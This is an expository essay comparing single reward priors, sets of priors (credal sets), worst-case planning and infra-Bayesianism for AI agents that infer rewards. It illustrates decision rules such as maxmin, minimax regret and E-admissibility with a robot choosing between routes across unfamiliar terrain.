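# Sets of priors, worst-case planning and infra-Bayesianism as alternatives to a single prior over reward functions

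## How a prior over rewards can decide what an AI does

A reward function is a rule that scores states, actions or whole histories, and an AI agent built around one tries to get a high total score. Designers find it hard to write a rule that captures everything they care about, so some AI safety researchers have worked on agents that treat the right reward function as unknown and infer it from what the designers say and do. Before it has any evidence, such an agent needs a reward prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible reward functions. The agent updates this prior on evidence to get a reward posterior, which it uses to choose its actions.

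When the designers have given no evidence on a question, the agent still has to act, so it relies on whatever they put into the prior. One response is to keep a single prior and choose it carefully. Another is to use a set of priors and suspend judgement where they disagree. A more cautious version plans for the worst reward in the set. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision developed by Vanessa Kosoy and collaborators, uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world. An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case in the part they leave undescribed.

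### Inferring a reward from evidence

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which models a world with a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a limit on the number of steps. A policy gives the action to take in each state at each step, or the probabilities of several actions. The optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. The reward function is an input to the model, so somebody has to supply it.

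Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that an agent should treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as the goal itself. In their example, an engineer called Alice tests a robot called Rob on grass and dirt. She writes a reward function that favours reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, but she doesn't think of lava, so the function gives lava an arbitrary score. If Rob later meets lava and follows the function literally, it may drive straight in.

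Rob can instead ask which true rewards would have led Alice to write what she wrote. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(r | E) ∝ P(E | r) × P(r)

Here r is a candidate reward function, E is the evidence, and P(r) is the prior probability of r. P(E | r) is the likelihood, the probability of that evidence if r were the true reward. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum of all of them gives posterior probabilities that add up to one. In other work the evidence is a human demonstration, or an answer about which of two behaviours is better, and the same formula applies with a different likelihood.

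For written reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a roughly competent designer, who is more likely to write a function if it produces good behaviour in the training environment. The probability that she writes a given function is proportional to exp(βV), where V is the expected true reward of that behaviour and β measures how good a designer she is. At β = 0 she writes at random, and as β grows she increasingly favours the functions that work best in training.

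The true reward in this model is a weighted sum of features, so much for each square of grass and so much for each square of lava. No training route touches lava. The weight on lava therefore multiplies zero on every route, and V comes out the same whether a square of lava is worth +5 or −1,000. Every possible lava weight gives Alice's function the same likelihood. Call that likelihood c. If all the candidate rewards share it, then

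P(r | E) = c P(r) / (sum of c P(r′) over all candidates r′) = P(r)

and the posterior equals the prior. A thousand further tests on grass and dirt would leave the lava weight exactly where it started.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that two reward functions which produce similar behaviour in training should count as equally likely. Strictly, this is true of their likelihoods. The two rewards end up equally probable only if the prior, which is an input to the method, gave them equal probability. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up in which the agent also queries the designer, makes only one assumption about the space of true rewards, that it has a prior from which an approximate posterior can feasibly be computed. This leaves the choice of prior open. More varied evidence helps up to a point. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer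 writes a separate reward function for each of several training environments and the robot combines them. This gives the robot evidence about more kinds of terrain, but not about terrain missing from all of those environments.

The standard way for an agent to act on its posterior is to maximise expected reward. Both *Inverse Reward Design* and the divide-and-conquer paper point out that this amounts to planning with the average of the candidate rewards. The spread around that average doesn't affect what the agent does. For that reason, the robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiments instead drew a sample of reward functions from its posterior and took the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample.

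Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried this in small simulated grid worlds, with lava on 5% of the test map and none in training. The robot avoided the lava, while a baseline that took the designer's reward function literally tended to drive into it. The robot learned from the inference itself only that its designer had given no guidance on lava. Since this evidence left the lava weight open, the sample could contain reward functions that penalize lava only because the prior had given them some probability. The researchers concede that a robot that plans this way also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold.

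### Two routes

A smaller example shows the effect of the prior on its own. A robot can reach its destination by a long route or a short one. The long route crosses familiar ground and gives a reward of 6. The short route crosses a kind of terrain the robot never encountered in training. Its reward is 10 if that terrain is harmless and −90 if the designers would forbid crossing it.

Let p be the probability that the terrain is forbidden. The short route is then worth

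10 × (1 − p) − 90 × p = 10 − 100p

in expectation. It beats the long route when 10 − 100p is more than 6, that is, when p is below 0.04.

| Prior probability of "forbidden" | Short route | Long route | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | 6 | takes the short route |
| 0.04 | 6 | 6 | has no reason to prefer either |
| 0.10 | 0 | 6 | takes the long route |

Suppose two engineering teams have the same robot and the same training data, but one team sets p, the prior probability that driving across is forbidden, to 0.01 and the other sets it to 0.10. Most people would describe either probability as "probably fine", yet the first robot drives across and the second goes round. The available evidence favours neither prior, because "harmless" and "forbidden" predict the training data equally well.

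The prior decides what each robot does here only because the likelihood ratio is exactly one. Quite modest evidence would be enough to make the two robots act alike. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The first robot's prior of 0.01 that the terrain is forbidden means odds of 1 to 99, and the threshold of 0.04 means odds of 1 to 24. An observation a little more than four times as probable if the terrain is forbidden as if it is harmless, perhaps a warning sign, would therefore turn the first robot back. The second robot starts from odds of 1 to 9, so an observation nearly three times as probable if the terrain is harmless as if it is forbidden, perhaps a worn track, would send it across.

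The threshold also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the reward for crossing forbidden terrain were −990 instead of −90, the short route would be worth 10 − 1,000p and the choice would change at p = 0.004. The team would then have to justify choosing 0.003 rather than 0.005, with as little evidence as before. When a mistake would be very harmful, the decision can depend on a difference in the prior too small for anyone to justify.

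### Uncertainty without a number

One reaction to the example is that the mistake was asking for a number at all. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot. An insurer with decades of fire records faces risk, but the robot's builders have no comparable record of how often designers object to terrain they never mentioned. Economists and philosophers now call it Knightian uncertainty when an agent has no grounds for choosing a single probability.

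*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) started a serious debate about whether this distinction is real or only describes people who have not thought hard enough about their odds. Ellsberg asked people to imagine two urns, one with 50 red balls and 50 black ones, the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A bet pays $100 if a ball of the named colour is drawn. Most people preferred to draw from the urn with the known mix when betting on red, and also when betting on black.

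No single assignment of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring the known urn for both bets implies that red and black are each more probable there than in the unknown urn. But the probabilities of red and black add up to one in each urn, so they can't both be higher in the known urn.

Ellsberg put his examples to leading decision theorists to find people who would stand by such choices after thinking them over. Leonard Savage stood by them, even though they violate his own axioms of rational choice. Ellsberg thought that people in these situations act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, without actually expecting the worst.

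The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports another explanation of the urn choices, proposed by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein. They suggest that people bring a habit of suspicion from real life, where anyone who offers a bet probably knows something. An agent with ordinary probabilities and that suspicion can make the same choices. Some experiments also find the pattern less common than its fame suggests. So the urns do not prove that a rational agent must treat unknown odds differently from known ones, but they are a clear case in which thoughtful people wanted to, and in which a single prior cannot represent what they were doing.

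### Credal sets and three ways to choose

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions that represents an agent's uncertainty. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, and convex means that it includes every weighted average of any two of its members. The encyclopedia article compares the set to a committee whose members each have a complete set of precise opinions. Every member updates on new evidence by Bayes' rule, so evidence that leaves one prior unchanged also leaves the whole set unchanged. The vacuous set contains every distribution and represents total ignorance.

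For each option, the agent can calculate a lower expectation, which is the smallest expected value the option has under any distribution in the set. In Ellsberg's problem, if the chance of red in the unknown urn can be anything from 0 to 1, a $100 bet on red from that urn has a lower expectation of $0, and so does a $100 bet on black. Either bet on the known urn has a lower expectation of $50. An agent that ranks options by lower expectation can prefer the known urn for both colors without contradiction.

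Sometimes the set of probability distributions comes from data. *Imprecise probability foundations* (Quaeghebeur, 2026), lecture slides for a summer school in Munich, gives the example of eight people whose blood was typed with a cheap test that cannot tell group A from group B. Five have A or B, one has AB and two have O, so the share with group A could be anything from none to five eighths. A doctor wants to choose whichever of two treatments has the higher expected effectiveness, and each treatment's effectiveness varies by blood group. If all five have group A, the expected effectiveness is 0.425 for the first treatment and 0.4875 for the second. If all five have group B, the values are swapped. These two cases are the extreme points of the set. Checking them is enough to find the lowest and highest expected effectiveness, because an expected value over a closed, convex set reaches its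 lowest and highest values at extreme points.

The same shortcut works for the robot. If its builders allow every value of p from 0.01 to 0.05 instead of picking one, only 0.01 and 0.05 need checking. Under a given distribution, an option's regret is how much lower its expected value is than the best option's.

| | Value at p = 0.01 | Value at p = 0.05 | Lower expectation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
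| Long route | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Short route | 9 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Maxmin expected utility, a rule for which economists later found axioms, picks the option whose lowest expected utility across the set of priors is highest. Here that is the long route, whose lowest expected utility is 6, compared with 5 for the alternative.

An agent using minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. If p is 0.01, it gets 3 points less on the long route than on the short one. If p is 0.05, it gets 1 point less on the short route than on the long one. The agent therefore takes the short route.

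Maximality permits any option unless some other single option is better under every distribution in the set. The short route is better at 0.01 and the long route at 0.05, so the rule permits both, and something outside the rule has to determine which one the robot takes. This differs from a tie, which would break if the value of the long route rose from 6 to 6.5. Maximality would still permit both routes, because the value of the short route would still range from 5 to 9.

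So one set of priors yields three different verdicts. When the range of p has 0.04 inside it, maxmin chooses as a single-prior agent would if its prior were the upper end of the range, and minimax regret chooses as one would if its prior were the midpoint. With the range from 0.01 to 0.05, those priors are 0.05 and 0.03, which fall on opposite sides of the threshold. With the vacuous set they are 1 and 0.5, so the robot takes the long way round under both rules. These equivalences hold for this simple choice, with one sure option and one unknown quantity, but are not guaranteed in richer problems.

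The philosopher Isaac Levi, who gave credal sets their name, defended them from the 1970s on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes his view that a definite number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence. Peter Walley's 1991 book, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, brought the mathematics together and made "imprecise probability" the common name for the field. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) applied the same tools to a learning agent. Its setting is equivalent to a game where the agent picks an action each round and an adversary picks the distribution of outcomes from a set attached to that action.

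Levi's complaint about arbitrary numbers also applies to the robot's prior, and using a set of priors partly answers it. Builders who cannot choose between 0.01 and 0.05 no longer have to. If their range were 0.10 to 0.50, every prior in it would favour the long route, so all three rules would agree and the exact figure would not matter. But the builders chose the range from 0.01 to 0.05 without any data about the terrain. Had they stopped at 0.03, the lower expectation of the short route would have been 7 and the maxmin robot would have taken it. They also had to pick a decision rule, and with the range from 0.01 to 0.05 that choice alone changed the route. Do sets of priors, worst-case planning and infra-Bayesianism make an agent's behaviour depend less on an arbitrary choice, or do they move that choice to the edges of the set and the rule for using it?

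## The case for one carefully chosen prior

Defenders of a single prior begin by pointing out that the robot has to choose a route. It still has to choose if it declines to estimate p, the probability that the designers would forbid the unfamiliar terrain, because standing still is also a choice. Its choices also imply a value of p. Suppose the builders vary the reward s for the long route and note where the robot switches. A robot that maximises expected reward is indifferent when 10 − 100p = s, so p = (10 − s)/100. If it takes the short route when s is below 7 and the long route when s is above 7, it acts as if p were 0.03, so its builders may as well choose that number openly and give reasons for it.

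A robot that uses maxmin expected utility doesn't reveal one number in this way. If p ranges from 0.01 to 0.05 across its set of priors, it chooses between the routes as if p were 0.05. But it will give up at most 1 unit of reward for a ticket that yields 100 if the terrain is forbidden, as if p were 0.01. Coherence arguments are relevant to whether this mismatch is a fault.

### What the coherence arguments assume

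A coherence argument tries to show that an agent with inconsistent odds or preferences can be led into a sure loss. The simplest is the Dutch book. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, has spent $1.20 to get $1. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued in the 1920s and 1930s that an agent can avoid all such losses only if its prices obey the laws of probability. The argument assumes that the agent has one price per ticket for both buying and selling. The maxmin robot buys the ticket on "forbidden" at 1 or less, sells it at 5 or more, and does nothing between those prices, so nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

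A money pump exploits an agent's preferences instead. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each swap and keep swapping forever. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences between lotteries have an expected-utility representation if and only if they meet four axioms. Transitivity rules out the cycle of A, B and C. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves the preference between them unchanged. Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that even the tiniest chance of them outweighs any ordinary gain. Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This theorem takes the probabilities as given. Savage's later theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences, and it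 also assumes completeness.

Defenders of imprecision mostly object to completeness. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes indifference, a judgement that two options are equally good, from indecision, the lack of any judgement about how they compare. Indecision can leave an agent worse off. Suppose an agent holds a prize A+, slightly better than A, and can't rank a third prize B against either. It may swap A+ for B, since it has no preference against doing so, and then swap B for A. The agent can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up.

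*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) reviews the theorems usually cited to show that an agent risks choosing a dominated strategy unless it acts as an expected utility maximiser. (A strategy is dominated if another one is never worse and sometimes better.) Thornley pointed out that none of the theorems states this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, is about which preferences have a certain representation and contains nothing about losses. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the claim precisely and proves it false in general. So the arguments give agents that already have complete preferences a reason to maximise expected utility, but they leave open whether an agent should have complete preferences.

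### Soares's objection to maxmin

Precise Bayesians, who use a single probability distribution, can also attack the alternatives. In *Knightian uncertainty*, Soares (2014) argued that maxmin is a bad rule even for people who want to be cautious. He describes two imaginary Bayesians who would behave just as maxmin requires. Paranoid Perry is certain that nature will settle every ambiguous matter against it. Cautious Caul thinks that every world in its range exists, and cares only about the one with the worst odds. Soares considers both irrational, and maxmin irrational for the same reasons.

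His main example is a game with two boxes, each with two drawers.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,300 (expected value $3) | gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,500 (expected value $5) | gain $10 |

The player picks a drawer without knowing which box is on the table, and has Knightian uncertainty about the box but not about the gambles. Drawer A has a worst-case expected value of $3 and drawer B has one of $2. A player following maxmin therefore picks drawer A, which loses $1,000 99% of the time. Soares expects that most people would pick B. A Bayesian who valued every dollar equally would pick A only if the probability of Box 1 were above 5/6. Maxmin applies worst-case reasoning only to the uncertainty its user has labelled Knightian and ordinary expected value to the rest, and Soares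 thinks the line between them is arbitrary.

He would put the caution into the utilities instead. Suppose someone offers him a choice between a sure $100 and a roll of a thousand-sided die that costs him $898 on a 1 and pays $101 otherwise. The die is better by a tenth of a cent on average. He would still take the $100, because losing $898 would hurt more than the extra dollars would help. If the amounts were in units of utility, he would roll the die, because utilities already account for how much a loss hurts.

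This also explains why someone might turn down each of two bets but accept the pair, a pattern that seems to call for Knightian uncertainty. Soares would refuse to pay $1,000,000 for a promise of $2,000,001 if a coin lands heads. He would refuse the same bet on tails, but he would take both together for a sure gain of $1. He has an ordinary probability for heads and is unwilling to risk losing a million dollars. In economics, *A Bayesian model of Knightian uncertainty* (2015) makes a similar case, describing an agent that has ordinary beliefs about the parameter governing its future income and can still take precautions that look excessive to an outsider.

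Putting caution into the utilities cannot explain Ellsberg's pattern, because his bets all pay $100 or nothing and no change to the value of money can make the known urn better for both colours. A Bayesian would need another reason to prefer it for both, such as suspicion of whoever offers the bet. This approach is also awkward for the robot, because the reward is exactly what it is uncertain about. A larger penalty only lowers the threshold for p, and the robot's builders still have to decide whether p is above or below it.

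Soares also argues that maxmin makes it harder to reason about one's own ignorance. Suppose a tennis match is over, and someone has a complicated logical sentence that is true exactly if Anabel won. The right probability is 0 or 1, but they haven't worked out which. If they treat this as Knightian uncertainty and follow maxmin, they will refuse a bet at a billion to one on the player of their choice, because whichever player they choose, they lose the stake in the worst case. They could accept the bet if a fair coin picked the player, since they would then have an even chance of winning whoever won the match. But they would have to commit to the coin's choice beforehand, because if they applied maxmin again after it landed, they would refuse the bet.

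He overstates some of his criticisms. For example, he writes that maxmin agents must play defensively however favorable their environment proves to be, which is true only when the evidence doesn't narrow their set of priors. He accepts that maxmin can be a useful rule of thumb for people, who tend to be overconfident and rarely have the stakes of a choice expressed as utilities.

### Elga's two bets

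In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues against imprecise probabilities in general by asking how someone who holds them should bet. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Someone asked for the probability that the next object will be toothpaste might answer with a range, such as 10% to 80%. To test how a person with such a range should bet, Elga offers two bets, one straight after the other, on a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow.

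| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

The agent cares only about money and values every dollar equally. It knows from the start that both offers are coming and that it will learn nothing about H in between. Refusing both bets would be foolish, since taking both guarantees $5. An agent with a single probability x for H never refuses both. Bet A is worth 15 − 25x dollars to it and bet B is worth 25x − 10, so it takes only A if x is below 0.4, both if x is between 0.4 and 0.6, and only B if x is above 0.6.

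If x can be anything from 0.1 to 0.8, bet A is worth between −$5 and $12.50 and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. Rules like maximality, applied to each bet on its own, let the agent refuse A and then refuse B. Elga looks for a rule that forbids this and finds fault with every candidate. An agent could act on the midpoint of its range, 0.45. It would then value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, but evidence too vague to support a probability of exactly 0.45 seems too vague to support that price. The agent could instead narrow its range to between 0.6 and 0.8 after refusing A, and so accept B, but it would then be changing its beliefs about the weather without new evidence about the weather. Or it could judge whole sequences of choices, or plan to take B if it refuses A. Elga replies that B has the same payoffs whether or not A came first, so an agent that cares only about money can't be required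 to accept B in one case and not in the other.

Elga had wrongly counted maxmin among the rules that allow an agent to refuse both bets. Sahlin and Weirich's *Unsharp sharpness* (2014) and Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* (2014) defended maxmin against him, and he conceded the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Mahtani's *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (2016) sets out the reasoning for an agent whose probabilities for H range from 0.1 to 0.8. If the agent has taken A, it will take B, because holding both bets guarantees $5, while holding A alone has a lower expectation of −$5. If it has refused A, it will refuse B, because taking B has a lower expectation of −$7.50 and refusing leaves it with $0. An agent that foresees this is choosing at the start between $5 and nothing, so it takes A. Chandler proved that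 maxmin never leads to both refusals, whatever the range, provided the agent knows its own set of priors and is certain that it will choose rationally, keep the same beliefs about H and remember its first choice. He also proved that maximality can permit both refusals under the same conditions.

Mahtani doesn't think that looking ahead solves the imprecise agent's problem. Someone with no settled opinion about whether it will rain in London on a day years from now might decide more or less on a whim whether to pay 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does. Such a person can't predict whether they will take bet B. This is a fair point about people, and Mahtani notes that it also counts against Elga, since his view makes nearly everyone irrational. It applies less to a robot that runs a maxmin program, because the robot will give the same answer each time and can work it out in advance.

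Builders who prefer maximality could apply it to complete plans. Taking both bets is $5 better than taking neither under every distribution, so maximality then rules out taking neither. Elga's objection to plans concerns what is rational at the moment of the second offer, but builders can program the robot to carry out the plan it chose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele go further and argue that it is acceptable for a rule to permit refusing both bets, as long as the rule doesn't require it.

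Even if Elga were right, his argument would not tell the robot's builders which probability to choose. He says that more than one sharp probability may be reasonable on the same evidence. The teams that chose 0.01 and 0.10 would both meet his standard, but their robots would take different routes.

### A prior over the prior

Builders who can't decide between probabilities of 0.01 and 0.10 could tell the robot that they are unsure which is right. Carr (2019) argues in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* that people can respond to unclear evidence in a similar way, by being uncertain which probability it supports. She also argues that a range is no less arbitrary than a single probability, since someone who settles on 0.2 to 0.8 has to explain why the upper limit isn't 0.80001.

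A hierarchical prior gives probabilities to the possible values of p. The expected reward of the short route depends only on their average, since

E[10 − 100p] = 10 − 100 × E[p]

Suppose the builders put a weight w on 0.10 and the rest on 0.01. The average is 0.01 + 0.09w, which reaches 0.04 when w is one third. With equal weights, the average is 0.055 and the robot goes round. With a weight of one quarter on 0.10, it is 0.0325 and the robot drives across. The builders now have to say whether w is above one third instead of whether p is above 0.04. They could add a third level with probabilities for w, but these would average out to a single w in the same way.

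The extra level matters once evidence arrives. Let p be the share of all unmentioned kinds of terrain that the designers would forbid. One team's prior over p is Beta(1, 19), which is equivalent to 20 past rulings, one of them a ban. Another team's is Beta(10, 190), equivalent to 200 past rulings, ten of them bans. Both priors have a mean of 0.05, so both robots start out taking the long route. If the designers then rule on ten kinds of terrain and permit them all, the first mean falls to 1/30, or about 0.033, and the second to 10/210, or about 0.048. The first robot now drives across the terrain it was avoiding, while the second still takes the long route.

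### Priors that try to be neutral

If nobody has grounds for choosing one prior over another, perhaps some prior is neutral. The principle of indifference gives equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. A uniform prior on p from 0 to 1 has a mean of 0.5, which makes the short route worth −40, so the robot takes the long one. But the builders might equally say that they don't know the order of magnitude of p, and give the stretch from 0.001 to 0.01 the same probability as the stretch from 0.01 to 0.1. A prior like this, uniform in log p, can't extend all the way down to zero, so it needs a lower limit L. Its mean is

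(1 − L) / ln(1/L)

With L at 10⁻¹², the mean is about 0.036, so the short route is worth about 6.4 and the robot drives across. With L at 10⁻⁶, the mean is about 0.072 and the robot goes around. The decision changes between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹¹, so the route can depend on which of these two values the builders choose for L.

Chandler gives a general version of the problem. Someone who knows nothing about a quantity X presumably knows nothing about 1/X either, but a uniform distribution over one is not uniform over the other. If X lies between 1 and 2, a uniform prior over X puts the probability that X is below 1.5 at 1/2, while a uniform prior over 1/X puts it at 2/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar pair from climate science, the time ice stays in a cloud and the rate at which it falls.

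Maximum-entropy methods choose the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts. If the only possibilities are "harmless" and "forbidden", they give each a probability of one half. If the builders had instead listed 25 ways for terrain to be harmless and one way for it to be forbidden, the same methods would set p to 1/26, about 0.038, and the robot would drive across. Jon Williamson, who defends these methods, answers that the choice of language already encodes some of the evidence. That is plausible for the vocabulary of an established science, but less plausible for a list that the builders drew up for this robot.

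Simplicity priors favour hypotheses with short descriptions. In Ray Solomonoff's version, developed in the 1960s, each extra bit in the shortest program for a hypothesis roughly halves its probability. This prior is attractive because it gives every computable hypothesis some probability, so enough evidence can make the true one the most probable even if it is complicated. The length of a program depends on the programming language, but changing the language adds or removes only a limited number of bits, because a translator between two languages has a fixed length. Plentiful evidence will outweigh the difference.

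The robot has no evidence about the terrain, so in its case the difference remains. Suppose a reward function that forbids the terrain takes five more bits to write than one that permits it. The odds are then 1 to 32, p is about 0.030, and the robot drives across. If the ban takes only four extra bits in another language, p is about 0.059 and the robot goes round. If the language had a short expression for "avoid anything unfamiliar", the ban might even be the simpler hypothesis. A robot that averages over every reward function consistent with a human demonstration also needs weights for them, so it has the same difficulty.

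### Rerunning the decision

Careful Bayesians usually try other priors before relying on one. In a sensitivity analysis, they work out the decision under several reasonable priors and see whether it changes.

| Prior | Mean of p | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5 | −40 | 6 | long |
| Uniform in log p, from 10⁻⁶ | 0.072 | 2.8 | 6 | long |
| Uniform in log p, from 10⁻¹² | 0.036 | 6.4 | 6 | short |
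| Simplicity, four extra bits | 0.059 | 4.1 | 6 | long |
| Simplicity, five extra bits | 0.030 | 7.0 | 6 | short |

The answer changes, so the builders know to get more evidence about this terrain before letting the robot near it. With other rewards, the check would have reassured them. If the long route were worth 9.9, the threshold for p would be 0.001 and the robot would go round under all five priors. If the long route were also dangerous and worth −50, the threshold would be 0.6 and the robot would go across under all five.

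This is different from giving the robot a credal set, because the builders do the comparing and the finished robot still has only one prior. But if the priors disagree and no more evidence is available, the builders still have to choose one, and they might do so by looking at the size of the possible mistakes. Under each of the five priors in the table, the long route loses at most about 1 unit of expected reward compared with the better choice, whereas the short route could lose 46. That is a sensible reason to take the long route, but it is also an application of minimax regret, one of the decision rules for sets of priors.

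## The case for a set of priors and suspended judgement

The builders in the last section found that their five priors disagreed, but still had to give the robot one of them. Isaac Levi and Peter Walley, and more recently the decision theorist James Joyce, would let the robot keep all five. They think beliefs should be no more definite than the evidence behind them. If the evidence is thin, many distributions fit it, and an agent that settles on one claims to know more than it does.

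### What thin evidence supports

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Levi's distinction between two reasons a person may be unable to put a number on their degree of belief. They may have a definite degree of belief but be unable to state it exactly, as when someone can't say how confident they are of catching a train. Or they may have no definite degree of belief at all. Levi called this second condition indeterminacy and thought it was the interesting one. The robot's builders seem to be in this condition, because introspection can't reveal an opinion about terrain they never thought of.

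Only some kinds of ignorance call for a set of priors. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) recounts Joyce's example of a coin with a grey side and a black side. The coin could have any bias, but it was drawn at random from an urn in which every coin has a partner with the opposite bias. That symmetry supports a probability of exactly one half for grey. Without the urn, there is no evidence for that exact probability, but a flat prior still gives one half. *Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) raises the same objection with a die. If ignorance means equal probabilities, someone who knows nothing about the die has the same beliefs about the next roll as someone who knows it is fair.

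Precise Bayesians can accept that people often think in ranges and attribute this to limited computing power and poor introspection. Mark Kaplan disagrees, arguing that even an ideal reasoner would not be "giving evidence its due" if it had a complete set of preferences when the evidence was poor. If he is right, a faster computer would not make up for the robot's lack of evidence.

### Sweetening

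A flat prior doesn't express the same ignorance as a set of priors. Suppose the builders can defend any value from 0.01 to 0.07 for p, the chance that the terrain is forbidden. A robot with a flat prior over that range acts on the average, 0.04, and is indifferent between the routes. A robot with the whole range as its credal set values the short route at anywhere from 3 to 9, and maximality permits both routes.

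Philosophers call a small bonus to one option a sweetening. Like the narrower range earlier, a sweetening would break a tie, but it leaves both routes open to the robot with the set of priors. A bonus for the long route would have to be more than 3 to settle that robot's choice.

Similarly, any evidence about the terrain, however weak, decides the route for the robot with the flat prior. The robot with the set of priors has to go round only after an observation that is more than 4.1 times as probable if the terrain is forbidden as if it is harmless. It has to drive across only after one that is more than 1.8 times as probable if the terrain is harmless as if it is forbidden. Averaging the priors into one loses this information about how much evidence it would take to settle the question each way.

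A single choice doesn't show which kind of belief a robot holds, because two robots that take the same route today may respond differently to a bonus tomorrow. This complicates the argument that a robot's choices reveal its probabilities.

### Are best guesses arbitrary?

*Should you go with your best guess?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a harder case, which is whether pausing AI development would make a catastrophe such as human extinction less likely. A pause might give safety research time to catch up. It might also come too early to help, or hold back careful developers while reckless ones carry on. Someone who has weighed these possibilities may find neither side stronger, but also not think they are equally strong. They could name a probability if pressed, but the post argues that it wouldn't be their belief, because the evidence doesn't favour it over nearby probabilities.

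Suppose this person gives a little weight to an open letter in favour of a pause, with nearly 34,000 signatures. If the total rises to 40,000, someone who thought the two outcomes exactly equally likely should now lean towards a pause, but someone who had no idea should, according to the post, still have no idea. So a study that answers only the tractable parts of the question may leave the overall judgement as open as before.

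Carr objected that the ends of a range are arbitrary too. The post accepts this and treats the ends as rough stand-ins for something vague, but argues that having to make some choices arbitrarily is no reason to make all of them that way. The robot example partly supports this argument. With a range from 0.01 to 0.07, the builders could move either end inwards by 0.02 and maximality would still permit both routes, whereas a tiny change to a single prior near 0.04 can change the route. But if the range ended at 0.039, raising the upper end to 0.041 would change the verdict from "drive across" to "either".

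Another objection is that precise guesses have a good record. Skilled forecasters of world politics give exact percentages for murky questions and do much better than chance. The post replies that this record covers only certain kinds of question and a certain number of digits. Evidence that forecasters gain from the second decimal place would not show that they gain from the third. That reply has some force for the robot, since with a large enough penalty its choice could depend on the third decimal place of p. It is weaker where builders can check their guesses against a record of similar cases.

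### E-admissibility and maximality

Maximality compares options two at a time. Levi favoured a stricter rule, E-admissibility, which permits an option only if it is best, or tied for best, under at least one distribution in the set. The two rules agree when there are only two options but can disagree when there are three or more.

Suppose the robot can also cut across a corner of the unfamiliar terrain. The benefits and dangers of this option are halfway between those of the other two. Subtracting 0.5 for the extra steering gives it a value of 7.5 − 50p.

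| | p = 0.01 | p = 0.04 | p = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Corner | 7 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Long route | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The short route beats the corner when p is below 0.05 and loses to it above that. The long route beats the corner when p is above 0.03 and loses to it below that. Neither route beats the corner across the whole range, so maximality permits all three. But at every value of p, at least one route beats the corner, so E-admissibility rules the corner out.

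E-admissibility takes more work to apply than maximality. Checking the ends of the range is enough for maximality, but an E-admissible option may be best only somewhere in between. For example, if the corner were worth one unit more, it would be the best choice at p = 0.04, with 6.5 against 6 for each of the others, but not at either end.

Mogensen, who calls E-admissibility the "liberal rule", points out that no pairwise ranking of options can reproduce it. It permits the corner when the only alternative is the short route, and when the only alternative is the long route, but not when both are available. He also thinks it rules out the preference for known odds in Ellsberg's problems, which no single distribution supports. He claims only that every rival to maximality has faults at least as serious, not that maximality is the one correct rule. For the corner, though, the stricter rule, E-admissibility,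 seems right, because the robot could have done better whatever the value of p.

The dispute goes away if the robot can toss a coin. A fair toss between the short and long routes is worth 8 − 50p, which is 0.5 more than the corner under every distribution, so maximality now rules out the corner as well. More generally, the two rules agree when an agent can choose any lottery over a finite list of options and its credal set is closed and convex. But once the coin has landed, the robot has to follow a particular route, and neither route beats the corner under every distribution, so its builders must make it stick to the result of the toss.

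### What the robot does when the choice stays open

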